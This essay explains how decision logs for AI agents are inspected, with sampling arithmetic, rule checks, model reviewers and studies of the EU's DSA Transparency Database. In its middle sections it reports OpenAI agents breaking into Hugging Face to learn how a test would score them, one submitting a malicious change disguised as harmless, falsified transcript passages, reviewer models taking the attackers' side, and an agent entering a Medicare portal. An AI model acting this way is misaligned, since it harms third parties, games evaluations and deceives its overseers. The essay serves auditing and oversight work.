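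This pattern is worrying for a refund log, because a customer who reads a fluent explanation of a wrong refusal may accept it. But people in these experiments had little to check the explanation against, while the lamp customer has the terms on the website. An explanation that includes the rule and the dates lets her find the contradiction herself, whereas "our system reviewed your claim carefully" might raise her trust without helping her.

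Neither experiment involved refused customers or counted appeals. If explanations do lead even a few people to object, the effect could be large, because every affected customer becomes an inspector of her own entry. The average number of wrong refusals up to the first objection is 1 divided by the share of customers who object:

| Share of wrongly refused customers who object | Wrong refusals up to the first objection | Time at 20 an hour |
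|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 5 hours |
| 5% | 20 | 1 hour |
| 20% | 5 | 15 minutes |

Customers also need time to read the message and reply, and help desk staff have to recognise that an objection may point to a fault. Even so, if 5% object, the retailer could learn of the problem sooner than by reading the log daily.

The retailer could measure the effect by randomly sending each customer one of two refusal messages, both of which meet the legal minimum. It should then have staff review a sample of refusals from each group, including some that nobody appealed, and compare what share of the wrongly refused customers appealed. Counting appeals would not be enough, since a confusing message might provoke many hopeless ones.

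## Inspecting the log after the fact

An inspector has to turn thousands of entries into a finding that other people can rely on. For the retailer's March log, her work would go in this order:

1. **Fix the claim.** Before opening any entries, she writes down the statement she is testing, with its policy, period, records and decision rule. Here it is that the agent refunded every valid claim of up to $150 in March.
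2. **Check integrity.** She recomputes the hashes and compares them with the checkpoints that a witness kept.
3. **Check completeness.** She matches the log with the help desk's list of claims and the processor's list of payments.
4. **Sample.** She chooses entries, redoes each decision from its inputs and the terms on the website, and notes the wrong ones.
5. **Investigate.** For each wrong decision she looks for the cause and for the earliest entry with the same fault.
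6. **Record the finding.** She writes down which records she used, when she read them, how she chose the entries, what she concluded and which records were missing.
7. **Correct.** The retailer puts the wrong decisions right.

If she sampled the log before checking that it was complete, she could get a clean result even if all the bad entries were missing. But the retailer sometimes has to correct a fault before she finishes her inspection. If the agent is still refusing valid claims, the retailer should restore the old rules at once and keep a copy of the faulty ones for her.

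### Three verdicts

For a claim that every action met a policy, Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy.
- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records cover every such action and that each one met the policy.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the one that is missing.

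Such a claim is much easier to contradict than to support. Entry 2,817 alone contradicts the retailer's claim, even if half of the other records are lost, but supporting the claim would require every record.

Zhao and colleagues' constructed email case shows how the verdict changes with the evidence. The claim, as narrowed earlier, is that a person approved a permission in advance for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March. The auditor meets five states of evidence:

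| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's list of tools and its approval settings | March claim undecidable, because settings don't record any emails |
| B | Agent's log, server's log and mail gateway's log, which agree on one email | This email met the policy; the auditor still has to match the others |
| C | A delivery to a press address, and a complete server log with no permission for it | This email broke the policy; March claim contradicted |
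| D | An email without a permission or correlation identifier; the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| E | A signed agent's log that verifies and lists three emails; the gateway's log lists four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In state C, an auditor who finds no permission can infer that none existed only if the server's log is complete. In state D, the permission may have been in the lost hour, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. In state E, a person may have sent the fourth email from the account the agent uses.

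If missing records lead to a verdict of "undecidable", an operator could benefit from losing awkward ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore want the auditor to report a lost log as a record-keeping failure, separately from the verdict. They leave open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing. The retailer could settle that in advance by promising to treat any claim without a log entry as wrongly refused.

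Nobody has yet measured how reliably auditors reach the right verdict by inspecting a log after the fact. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing this by planting known violations in complete records, deleting some of the records, and counting the auditors' correct and incorrect verdicts.

### How many entries to read

Zhao and colleagues leave sampling aside, and a sample can't support a claim about every decision. It can contradict the claim, however, and it can put an upper limit on the error rate. If a share p of the entries is wrong and the inspector reads n entries chosen at random:

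chance of seeing at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, she needs n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up. The faulty update caused 200 wrong refusals on 12 March and 480 in all, so the retailer's figures fit into the table like this:

| Share of entries that are wrong | Entries to read | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% (12 March, 200 of 4,800) | 71 | 2 hours 22 minutes |
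| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.32% (all of March, 480 of 148,800) | 928 | 31 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |

Her chance of finding an error in a random sample depends on how rare the errors are, and hardly at all on the size of the log unless she reads a large part of it. A fault that lasted one day affects few of a month's entries, so with 299 random entries from the whole of March, she would have only a 62% chance of seeing one of the wrong refusals.

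Deciding exactly what to test before sampling reduces how much she has to read. The promise covers only claims of up to $150, and the 480 refusals make up 1.1% of those. If she samples only those claims, she needs 278 entries instead of 928.

If she reads 299 entries from the whole month and finds nothing wrong, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of March's decisions were wrong. That could still be nearly 1,500 errors. This assumes she recognises every error she sees. If she misses one in five, she needs to read 373 entries to have the same confidence.

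She should pick the entry numbers herself, at random, after a checkpoint has fixed the contents of the log. If the retailer knew the numbers earlier, it could alter those entries before the checkpoint. Better still, she can draw the sample from the help desk's list of claims and look up each one in the log, because this also reveals any sampled claim that has no entry.

#### Sampling by risk

Most decisions in a random sample are ones nobody had reason to doubt. An inspector who wants to find faults quickly should start with the entries most likely to contain them, such as refusals, approvals just under $150, decisions that staff overruled, and anything from the first hours after an update. At the retailer, the agent normally approves small claims and passes on the rest, so 480 refusals stand out, and the inspector will find the fault after two minutes, in the first one she reads.

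The drawback is that such a sample says little about the overall error rate. Suppose she reads 100 of the 480 refusals and 200 of the other 148,320 decisions. All 100 refusals are wrong and the other 200 entries are correct. A third of what she read was wrong, but she has to weight each group by its size:

estimated errors = 480 × 100/100 + 148,320 × 0/200 = 480, or 0.32% of all decisions

The second group could still contain many errors. After checking 200 of its entries and finding no errors, she can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1.5% of the group, or about 2,200 decisions, are wrong. So she should keep a random sample alongside the targeted one and report how she chose each.

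### Checking every entry by rule

Software can check all 148,800 entries in the time it takes a person to read one. For the refund log, useful rules would flag:

- an approval above $150 without a person's involvement
- a refusal for lateness less than 31 days after delivery
- a policy version that nobody signed off
- an hour with many more refusals than usual

The lateness rule would have caught the first wrong refusal within seconds if its author had taken the 30-day limit from the website. If the rule had instead read the limit from version 42 of the agent's own policy, it would have passed all 480 wrong refusals. A check on an agent's decisions needs a source for the right decision that is separate from the agent's policy.

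Rules take little computing power and give the same result every time, and the retailer can test them on a few entries with known errors. But they miss errors that their writers didn't foresee, and they can't determine whether a photograph shows a broken lamp.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read comments, photographs and stated reasoning, but the published error rates are discouraging. The best model in Dai and colleagues' tampering test caught 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Li and colleagues' jury of models missed most of the incorrect analyses it reviewed. Neither test involved refunds, so the retailer would have to measure its own reviewer's error rates.

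Even a small false-alarm rate causes trouble when errors are rare. With the rates from the tampering test, a reviewer would produce these flags:

| Day | Wrong entries | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | 200 | 98 | 230 | 30% |
| A day with 0.1% errors | 5 | 2 or 3 | 240 | 1% |

On the quieter day, an employee would spend eight hours on false alarms to find two or three errors. The share of flagged entries is also a poor estimate of the error rate. On 12 March it would be 6.8%, when only 4.2% were wrong. If the retailer knows its reviewer's rates, it can correct for them:

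true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For 12 March, that gives (6.8% − 5%) / (49% − 5%), or about 4.2%. The correction gives the number of errors but doesn't identify them.

#### What happened when models read 1,300 transcripts

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a much larger review. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined how OpenAI's agents came to break into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

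The reviewing agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. METR believes a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but people alone could not have finished the work in the time available. METR does not give an error rate.

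GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer thought the first might have made the incident sound too worrying, partly because other agents had approved the change. METR saw no case of a reviewer lying, but was not confident it would have noticed one.

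METR did not give the same transcripts to an unrelated model, so it is unclear how much of this came from shared blind spots and how much from general weakness. There is reason to expect shared blind spots. If the refund agent reads the delivery date "03/12" as 3 December, a reviewer built on the same model will probably read it that way too and find nothing wrong.

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, they will both miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but 20% if they miss the same errors. The retailer should therefore use a reviewer from a different supplier. Models trained on similar text may still share some weaknesses, so a person should also read a random sample of what the reviewer passed.

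An organisation that plans to use an AI model to review its logs should test the model on real entries before an incident. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial models refused to analyse the attack because their safety filters mistook its log for an attack in progress. The company instead ran an open-weight model on its own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

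### Hugging Face: two companies with half the records each

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it through monitoring that uses language models to sort security alerts. Other models then went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Yet when the company disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it did not know whose agents had attacked it or which model they used.

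OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not notice the intrusion until well after Hugging Face had contained it, according to unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the discovery from an OpenAI talk. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and realised that its own agents were responsible.

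Hugging Face's count of recorded actions is best treated as a minimum. In its disclosure, the company refers to the "full attacker action log", but in its later technical timeline it counts about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). It rebuilt them from logs on an outside sandbox that the agents had used, and matched them with its own platform's logs. Kuan, the developer of halo-record, told Zorz that Hugging Face could retrieve only some of the agents' logs. Zorz adds that a person reading one action a minute would need twelve days without a break to read the recovered actions.

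METR's investigators worked from OpenAI's side, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had agreed on seven questions with OpenAI in advance. They relied mainly on the transcripts and a copy of an unauthorised message board the agents had used to communicate. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

OpenAI at first provided only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Because that sample was selected by risk, it couldn't show how many agents had used the board without attacking anyone. OpenAI later searched for the board's address and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set.

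To test whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, though even if they had traced all 100 messages, up to 3% could have been missing. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity.

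Other records were missing or unreliable. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Some transcripts contained small falsified passages. Messages from an earlier board had disappeared on 6 July, when OpenAI replaced its hosting software to fix a security problem. An operator should copy the evidence before repairing the system.

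The investigators could still establish that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to find out how an automated test would score them. Hugging Face could see the commands in its own logs but not the motive, which METR inferred largely from the agents' stated reasoning and messages. Transcripts may not be enough to answer such questions. According to The Decoder, METR says investigators also need to interview staff and run the models themselves. In this case the investigators spoke to nine researchers, but OpenAI had deactivated the main model.

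### Medicare: a record that nobody read for 54 days

On 18 June, American time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents that the Australian government released in November:

| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since access |
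|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the access | 54 |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 14:12 | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 18 September | The agency is still checking its own logs | 91 |

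OpenAI and Services Australia both had records from the first day. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI had a record of the agent's run, among billions of others, but read it only in a review that it began after the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, the record might have stayed unread for longer. Services Australia had its server logs, but no one had used them to find the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why government systems had missed it.

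OpenAI knew by then, so the next 29 days had a different cause. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI has since said that it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies the details, and now thinks it should have shared its interim findings with them earlier. Its email then went to a public tip-off inbox, which staff checked once a day.

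OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records. That statement describes what OpenAI found in its own records. To support the stronger claim that the agent accessed no patients' records, an inspector would need an independent record of everything the agent did on the server. The agency's logs could provide one if they were complete, so its staff were right to keep checking them after reading OpenAI's assurance.

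### Correcting what the inspection finds

The retailer corrects a decision by adding an entry, and leaves the original as it was. For the lamp, the correction might contain:

| Field | Correction of 14 March |
|---|---|
| Refers to | Entry 2,817 of 12 March, with its hash |
| What was wrong | Rules 42 allowed 14 days; the terms on the website allow 30 |
| New decision | Refund $90.00 |
| Decided by | Head of customer service |
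| Incident number | The same for every claim that the faulty update affected |
| Payment | Reference from the payment processor |
| Notice to customer | Sent on 14 March |

The reference lets a reader who finds the old entry learn that it is no longer valid, if the log software also shows the link from the old entry to the new one. The incident number lets the inspector count the corrections. Without it, someone adding up March's refusals and refunds would count the lamp customer twice.

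The notice should tell the customer what went wrong and what the retailer has done about it: "We refused your $90.00 claim because our system applied the wrong time limit. We have refunded your card, and you don't need to do anything." If the retailer needs another week to find the cause, it should write to her now and explain later, because she may be about to throw the lamp away or buy another.

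One wrong decision usually means there are others. The inspector should search for the cause, because the same fault can produce different errors. A search for refusals under rules 42 with the code "outside refund period" returns only the 480 small claims that the agent refused. In those 24 hours the agent also passed 3,360 larger claims to staff. It refused a third of the small claims, so if the larger ones were similar, it may have described about 1,120 of them as too late. Employees who relied on its summaries may have refused valid claims for up to $500, and those refusals would appear in the log as decisions made by people.

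The retailer then has to check its own corrections. Each of the 480 entries should have a correction, and each correction should have a payment in the processor's record. Some payments will fail, and those cases stay open until the customer has her money.

Some of the people affected may have no entry in the log. If the retailer's website based its returns advice on rules 42, customers may have read that they were too late and never made a claim. The retailer can reach them only by looking up who received a delivery 15 to 30 days before the fault, or by announcing the mistake publicly.

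## What existing logs have shown in use

The European Union runs a public log of individual decisions that is far larger than the retailer's. Under its Digital Services Act (DSA), an online platform that removes or restricts something a user has posted must send that user a "statement of reasons" and file an anonymised copy in the DSA Transparency Database, which anyone can read. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have had to file these copies since September 2023, and other platforms since February 2024.

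In early September 2026, the home page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion entries from 367 platforms over 180 days. That is about 21 million a day, so the platforms file as many entries in 20 seconds as the refund agent does in a day. They marked 43% of these decisions as fully automated. Much of that automation is simpler than an AI agent, but the database still shows what happens when operators have to keep and publish a log.

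### How a platform files an entry

The European Commission's *API and Schema* explains how platforms submit entries to the database. A platform registers, tests its software against a practice version of the database, and sends entries through a web form or directly from its own systems. It can send up to 100 entries at a time. The database checks their format and gives each one an identifier and a time of receipt. If one entry in a batch has a mistake, the database rejects the whole batch, so a platform whose software ignores the error message loses up to 99 good entries.

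The main fields are:

| Field | Required | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction, such as removal, demotion or suspension | At least one | Fixed lists |
| Ground | Yes | Illegal, or against the platform's terms |
| Rule broken, with an explanation | Yes | Free text |
| Facts and circumstances | Yes | Free text, up to 5,000 characters |
| Category of violation | Yes | One of 16, such as "scams and/or fraud" |
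| Type of content | Yes | Fixed list, such as text, video or product |
| Countries where the restriction applies | Yes | Fixed list |
| Date of the content and date of the decision | Yes | Day only |
| What prompted the decision | Yes | The platform's own initiative, or one of three kinds of notice |
| Automated detection | Yes | Yes or no |
| Automated decision | Yes | Fully, partially or not automated |
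| The platform's own identifier for the entry | Yes | Text |
| Language of the content | No | Fixed list |
| Keywords that narrow the category | No | Fixed list |

One automation field records whether software found the post, and the other records whether software decided what to do about it. If software flags a post and an employee judges it, the platform would answer "yes" to the first and "not automated" to the second. The database rejects an invalid answer such as "maybe", but it accepts a false "not automated" because it can check only the form of an answer.

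The list has no field for the policy version or the model version. It also covers only restrictions, so if a user reports a threat and the platform leaves the post up, readers see no record of that decision.

### "Almost real-time"

The European Commission says that people can use the database to follow platforms' decisions "in almost real-time". According to its *General FAQ*, an entry appears on the search page, on the dashboard and in the daily download files the day after the platform files it.

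The longer delay is between the decision and the filing. The law requires platforms to file "without undue delay" but sets no deadline. *Automated Transparency*, by Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, examined 131 million entries from ten days in November 2023, from shops and app stores as well as social media. For content posted after the database opened, entries arrived an average of 9.6 days after the decision.

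Two years later some platforms had become much slower. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, analysed all 630 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the second half of 2025:

| Platform | Median delay before filing | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, Snapchat | Same day | None notable |
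| YouTube | About 1 day | Almost none |
| TikTok | 17.6 days | 36 days without any entries |
| X | 30.9 days | Almost no entries in the first 56 days |

Pinterest filed nothing for 16 days in October, then caught up within a week. LinkedIn and Snapchat show that same-day filing is feasible, though they filed far fewer entries than most of the others. If the retailer took as long as X to file, its faulty update would have caused about 14,800 wrong refusals before the first one was published.

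### Keeping and downloading the data

Readers can search single entries for 180 days. Under the European Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024), the daily files stay online for 540 days and then go into internal storage, while the dashboard keeps totals for five years. However, the Commission's *Explore Data Overview* lists five years for downloads too, and in August 2026 the Commission's download page still had a file from 26 September 2023, with 3,119,735 entries. Researchers who will need old entries would be safer copying them now, because the written policy would allow the Commission to withdraw them.

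The search page is useful for finding examples, but each search returns at most 10,000 results, according to slides from a talk at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference. Platforms file about that many entries in 41 seconds. Counting entries requires the daily files, which can reach 5 GB. The European Commission's free software, *dsa-tdb*, downloads these files and counts the entries that share the same features. The Commission's *Research API* lets researchers with an access token query entries directly, but only those from the last six months.

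Each file comes with a hash, so readers can tell whether their download is damaged. But the Commission supplies both the file and the hash, and could replace both. It also runs quality checks that may change the contents, which it announces. To detect later changes, readers have to keep the hash they received when they downloaded the file, as a witness keeps a checkpoint in a transparency log.

In July 2025 the Commission revised the categories to match a new format for platforms' periodic reports. It removed "Pornography or sexualized content", which had been the most common category at Pinterest and X. Readers can now follow that category across the change only by guessing where platforms have moved its entries. An operator that revises its reason codes should therefore keep the old code alongside the new one for a few months.

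### What platforms put in the fields

The "facts and circumstances" field should explain what happened in each case. Kaushal and colleagues found that Google Shopping, which filed more than half of the entries in their sample, used one standard text in 99.5% of its entries. TikTok used another in 98.5%: "The decision was taken pursuant to own-initiative investigations." Facebook and Instagram used only two sentences, one for content and one for accounts. AliExpress was the exception, naming the product and the problem, mostly in Chinese.

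These texts meet the requirement that the field not be empty. The retailer's equivalent would be 480 refusals that all read "we reviewed this claim under our policies". TikTok was filing about 1.8 million entries a day in that period, so a user could hardly have found her own entry to check it, let alone used it to argue her case.

Optional fields were less complete. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, studied 353 million entries from the first 100 days, again from the eight largest social media platforms. None of the eight gave the language of the content, although they must know it to sell advertising. Kaushal and colleagues found that the optional link to the law or terms was empty in 99.9% of entries.

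Fixed lists worked better, except where they lacked an option that platforms needed. Platforms often suspend whole accounts, but the list of content types has no option for an account. More than half of Facebook's and Instagram's early entries therefore had the type "other", with "account" typed in by hand. By late 2025 the share had risen above 75%. Two months before the launch, Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, had warned that the specifications were hard to understand and in many cases required the wrong information (Stanford CIS, 2023).

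An operator can avoid much of this by testing its fields on a few hundred real decisions before finalizing them. If a third of the entries end up under "other", the list of categories is wrong. Free-text fields need a different test, such as whether a stranger could tell two entries apart.

### Comparing the database with platforms' own reports

Platforms also have to publish periodic reports with totals. The log and the reports should describe the same decisions, so outsiders can compare them. In the first study by Trujillo and colleagues, the comparison took manual work because every platform used its own report format. A common format has applied since July 2025, and platforms published the first reports in that format in February 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says these reports help regulators and civil society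 hold platforms accountable.

The 2026 study compared those reports with the database. The second and third columns below count actions platforms took on their own initiative for violations of their terms. The last column counts all of a platform's entries, whatever the reason for the action. All figures are in millions.

| Platform | Own-initiative actions, database | Own-initiative actions, report | All entries in the database |
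|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 184.06 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 53.17 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 169.07 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 169.25 |
| YouTube, including ads | 49.15 | 78.20 | 51.88 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | 2.45 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | 0.18 |
| X | None | 20.87 | 0.22 |

Entries filed under the wrong heading can explain at most part of the difference, because at every platform except Facebook, the report listed more own-initiative actions than the database had entries of any kind. These seven shortfalls total about 176 million. Snapchat probably did misfile some entries, since it marked 1.76 million as responses to users' notices, while its report listed only 2,961 such actions.

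Late filing can't explain much of the difference either, since decisions made in June but filed in July would partly offset those made in December but filed in January. The platforms may have counted different things in the two places, such as a suspended account in one and each of its posts in the other. If they counted the same things, a great many decisions never reached the database.

The comparison doesn't show which of the two figures is right. Both come from the platform, so even if they matched exactly, one faulty system could have produced both. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams prepare the two figures. On their five-point scale for reporting quality, which involves judgment, X scored 1.00 for its database entries and 4.67 for its report.

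A matching total may be weak evidence that two records are consistent. In YouTube's figures for advertisements, the database and the report agreed to within 2% on the number of own-initiative actions but differed widely on the share that were automated.

### Who or what made the decision

The automation fields, which are the most relevant to readers interested in AI, are among the least reliable. In its first 100 days in the database, X marked all 466,400 of its entries as involving no automation. In its own report, for a partly overlapping period, X said it had used automated means for 36.5% of its actions on content and 74.3% of those on accounts. X also stated that it had acted on every item on the day it was posted, which would be unlikely if people had handled hundreds of thousands of posts without automation.

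TikTok classed 95% of its removals as automated in its database entries, but only 45% in its report. Facebook said in its report that it had removed 94% of violating content automatically, but it described none of its decisions as fully automated in the database. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, may count a decision as partially automated because employees check samples of the software's work afterwards.

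In late 2025, X still marked nearly all its entries as not automated, and Meta still had no fully automated ones. The 43% on the Commission's home page may therefore combine answers to several different questions.

It would help if the retailer defined "fully automated" more tightly in its refund log, for example to mean that no person saw the claim before the decision took effect. A decision would still count as fully automated if an employee had written the rules or reviewed a sample the next day. The retailer would also have to say how it classifies a decision when an employee approves the agent's summary without opening the claim.

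### What outsiders could not check

The database contains no posts, pictures or product pages. The Commission's FAQ directs researchers who want that content to a separate procedure under Article 40 of the DSA. An outsider can use the database to find that a platform contradicts itself, files late or repeats one sentence a million times, but can't tell whether a particular removal was right without seeing the content.

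On 5 October 2023, YouTube made about 732,000 decisions, compared with 113,000 on a typical day. Almost all the extra decisions disabled advertisements, and YouTube marked them as not automated, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Three larger surges followed in December. They may have been a clean-up of bad advertisements, a faulty rule or a backlog, but the researchers had no further data to determine the cause.

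The retailer's public log also leaves out the claims themselves, but it would still have exposed the faulty update because it includes the policy version. The operator can easily provide that field and publish the policy, and together they let an outsider check for one kind of error without seeing private material.

Missing information also limits what researchers can conclude about speed. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) covers 439 million entries from the first four months. Platforms applied 99% of their restrictions across the whole EU or European Economic Area. Decisions tended to take longer, and more often applied to one country, when people rather than software had detected the content. At TikTok, the median decision specific to France took effect more than 30 days after the content appeared.

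This might mean that people work slowly, that they get the hardest cases, or that the platform has too few people who read French. Papaevangelou and Votta wanted to examine language, but none of the eight platforms had supplied it. They would also have needed the content to judge how difficult the cases were.

Finally, an outsider can't tell from removal entries what a platform failed to remove. The reports give some idea, because platforms must now state how well their software performs. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy and 0.15% recall for its moderation of users' content. Recall is the share of violating items that the software catches, so it would catch one or two in every thousand. Accuracy can still be high because most videos break no rule and the software is right to leave them alone. These are YouTube's own figures. A reader can't check the recall from removal entries, and it is so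 low that YouTube may have calculated it in an unusual way.

### Is the database worth having?

The European Commission argues that the database opens platforms' decisions to scrutiny and makes illegal and harmful content easier to monitor. It points out that the public can search, read and download the entries without asking a platform. The studies above support the claim about scrutiny. Earlier reports gave only totals and came out months apart, and researchers could not have shown from X's report alone that the company was giving two incompatible accounts of its moderation.

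The database gives little information about how much illegal content there is, because platforms cite their own terms for nearly everything they remove (99.8% of entries in the sample used by Kaushal and colleagues). It also records only what platforms acted on, so the number of entries may rise because there is more harmful content or because platforms look harder for it.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, downloaded data from the database for *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025), which assesses whether the DSA's transparency rules give adequate insight into moderation. As the title indicates, ITIF wants the EU to improve the rules, which is compatible with the academic findings. The Commission deserves a little credit because a critic could base its assessment on the Commission's own data.

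Supporters of the DSA can point to nearly 50 million moderation decisions that platforms have overturned thanks to the law, a Commission figure reported in Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*. Those reversals came after users challenged decisions about themselves. Users learn of such decisions from notices the platforms send them, and nothing in the report links the reversals to the public database. For an operator with limited money, clear notices to customers probably take priority over a public log.

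The database could become much more useful without publishing any content. Trujillo and colleagues want more mandatory fields, clearer definitions of automation, and a way to distinguish what a platform restricted from what broke the rule. They also propose checking the periodic reports automatically before publication and hashing the submitted files. A regulator could also draw a random sample of entries and ask the platform for the content behind each.

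### Audit logs for business customers

Companies that buy AI assistants for their employees need a different kind of log, one that records how employees use them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all provide business customers with such audit or compliance logs. Microsoft supplies those for its Copilot assistant through Purview, its compliance service. The customer's administrators and investigators read these logs, which are not public.

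The supplier writes these logs, so an employee who misuses the assistant can't easily change a record that Microsoft keeps. But the customer depends on the supplier to decide which actions to log, and may not notice when an entry is missing.

In August 2025 Zack Korman, a security specialist, reported that Microsoft's Copilot could summarise a company file without the audit log recording that it had opened the file. Whether the entry appeared depended on how the user worded the request. Microsoft fixed the fault but, by Korman's account, decided not to tell customers. Such a fix affects only later entries, so a company investigating a leak from before the fix could have wrongly concluded from the log that nobody had used Copilot to read the file.

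The customer would have needed another record of which files Copilot opened, or a test of its own, to find the missing entries. In a simple test, an employee carries out a known set of actions with the assistant, waits for the longest logging delay the supplier has documented (this has been 24 hours for Microsoft 365 audit records), and then looks for each action in the log.

If all 20 test actions appear in the log, up to 14% of such actions could still be going unrecorded, at 95% confidence. If 299 test actions all appear, the figure falls to 1%. These limits apply only to actions like the ones tested, so the employee should vary the wording, file type and application. She should also repeat the test after each major update, which may give the agent new tools that don't write to the old log.

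A supplier's log would supplement the retailer's own decision log. The supplier can record that an account sent the model a request at 14:05, but it doesn't know that the request concerned a $90 lamp, that rules 42 were in force, or that the payment processor received no instruction. Before signing a contract, the retailer should ask which products and agent actions the log leaves out, whether entries contain the text of requests or only record that they were made, and how long the supplier keeps entries. If the supplier deletes its entries sooner than the retailer deletes its own, the retailer has to export them before they are deleted.

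### Reports of selected incidents

AI developers also run their own agents, and outsiders have even less access to those. In September 2026 OpenAI committed to reporting misbehaviour by its models, starting with six reports. The public learns more from such reports than it otherwise would, and an incident report can include things that a log entry can't, such as the cause, the people affected and what the company has changed.

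Incident reports can't show how often agents misbehave. Suppose the retailer had no public log and published six reports of wrong refusals for March. A reader might divide six by the month's 148,800 decisions and get an error rate of 0.004%. Even if all six reports were accurate, that rate would be too low, because there were actually 480 wrong refusals, 80 times as many as reported.

The company also has to notice an incident before it can report it, and OpenAI was late to notice both the Medicare intrusion and the attack on Hugging Face. A month without reports may mean that nothing happened or that nobody looked. An auditor with a complete log can tell which by reading a random sample.

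The company decides what counts as misbehaviour, when its investigation is complete enough to publish, and which details to leave out. It has good reasons for some of these decisions, since a report may describe a weakness that the affected organisation hasn't yet fixed. But readers can't tell whether a report was delayed for a reason like this or because the delay suited the company.

A developer could make selected reports more informative, without opening its whole log, by publishing the number of agent runs in the period, how many it reviewed, how it chose them, and how it defined an incident. Readers could estimate a rate of about 0.6% from six incidents in 1,000 randomly chosen runs, but they couldn't estimate a rate from six incidents that came to light because outsiders complained. The developer could also send a witness regular checkpoints of the full log.

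### The logs side by side

The table adds two public logs described earlier, the Alpha Arena trading contest and X's Community Notes. Alpha Arena is the only log in the table whose individual decisions any reader could compare with a record the operator had not written.

| Log | Writer | Unit | Delay | Readers | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA Transparency Database | The platform | One restriction | Same day to about 31 days before filing (medians, late 2025), then 1 day | Everyone | None; the platform's own reports allow a comparison of totals |
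| Suppliers' audit logs for business customers | The supplier | One recorded action by a user or assistant | 30 minutes to 24 hours for Microsoft 365 | The customer's administrators | The customer's own records and test actions |
| OpenAI's misbehaviour reports | OpenAI | One selected incident | Until OpenAI has found and investigated it | Everyone | Records of the affected organisation, if it has any |
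| Alpha Arena | Nof1, the organiser | One trading decision | Almost none | Everyone | The exchange's public record of trades |
| Community Notes | X | One note or rating | 48 to 72 hours (older guide) | Everyone | None; readers' old copies reveal later deletions |
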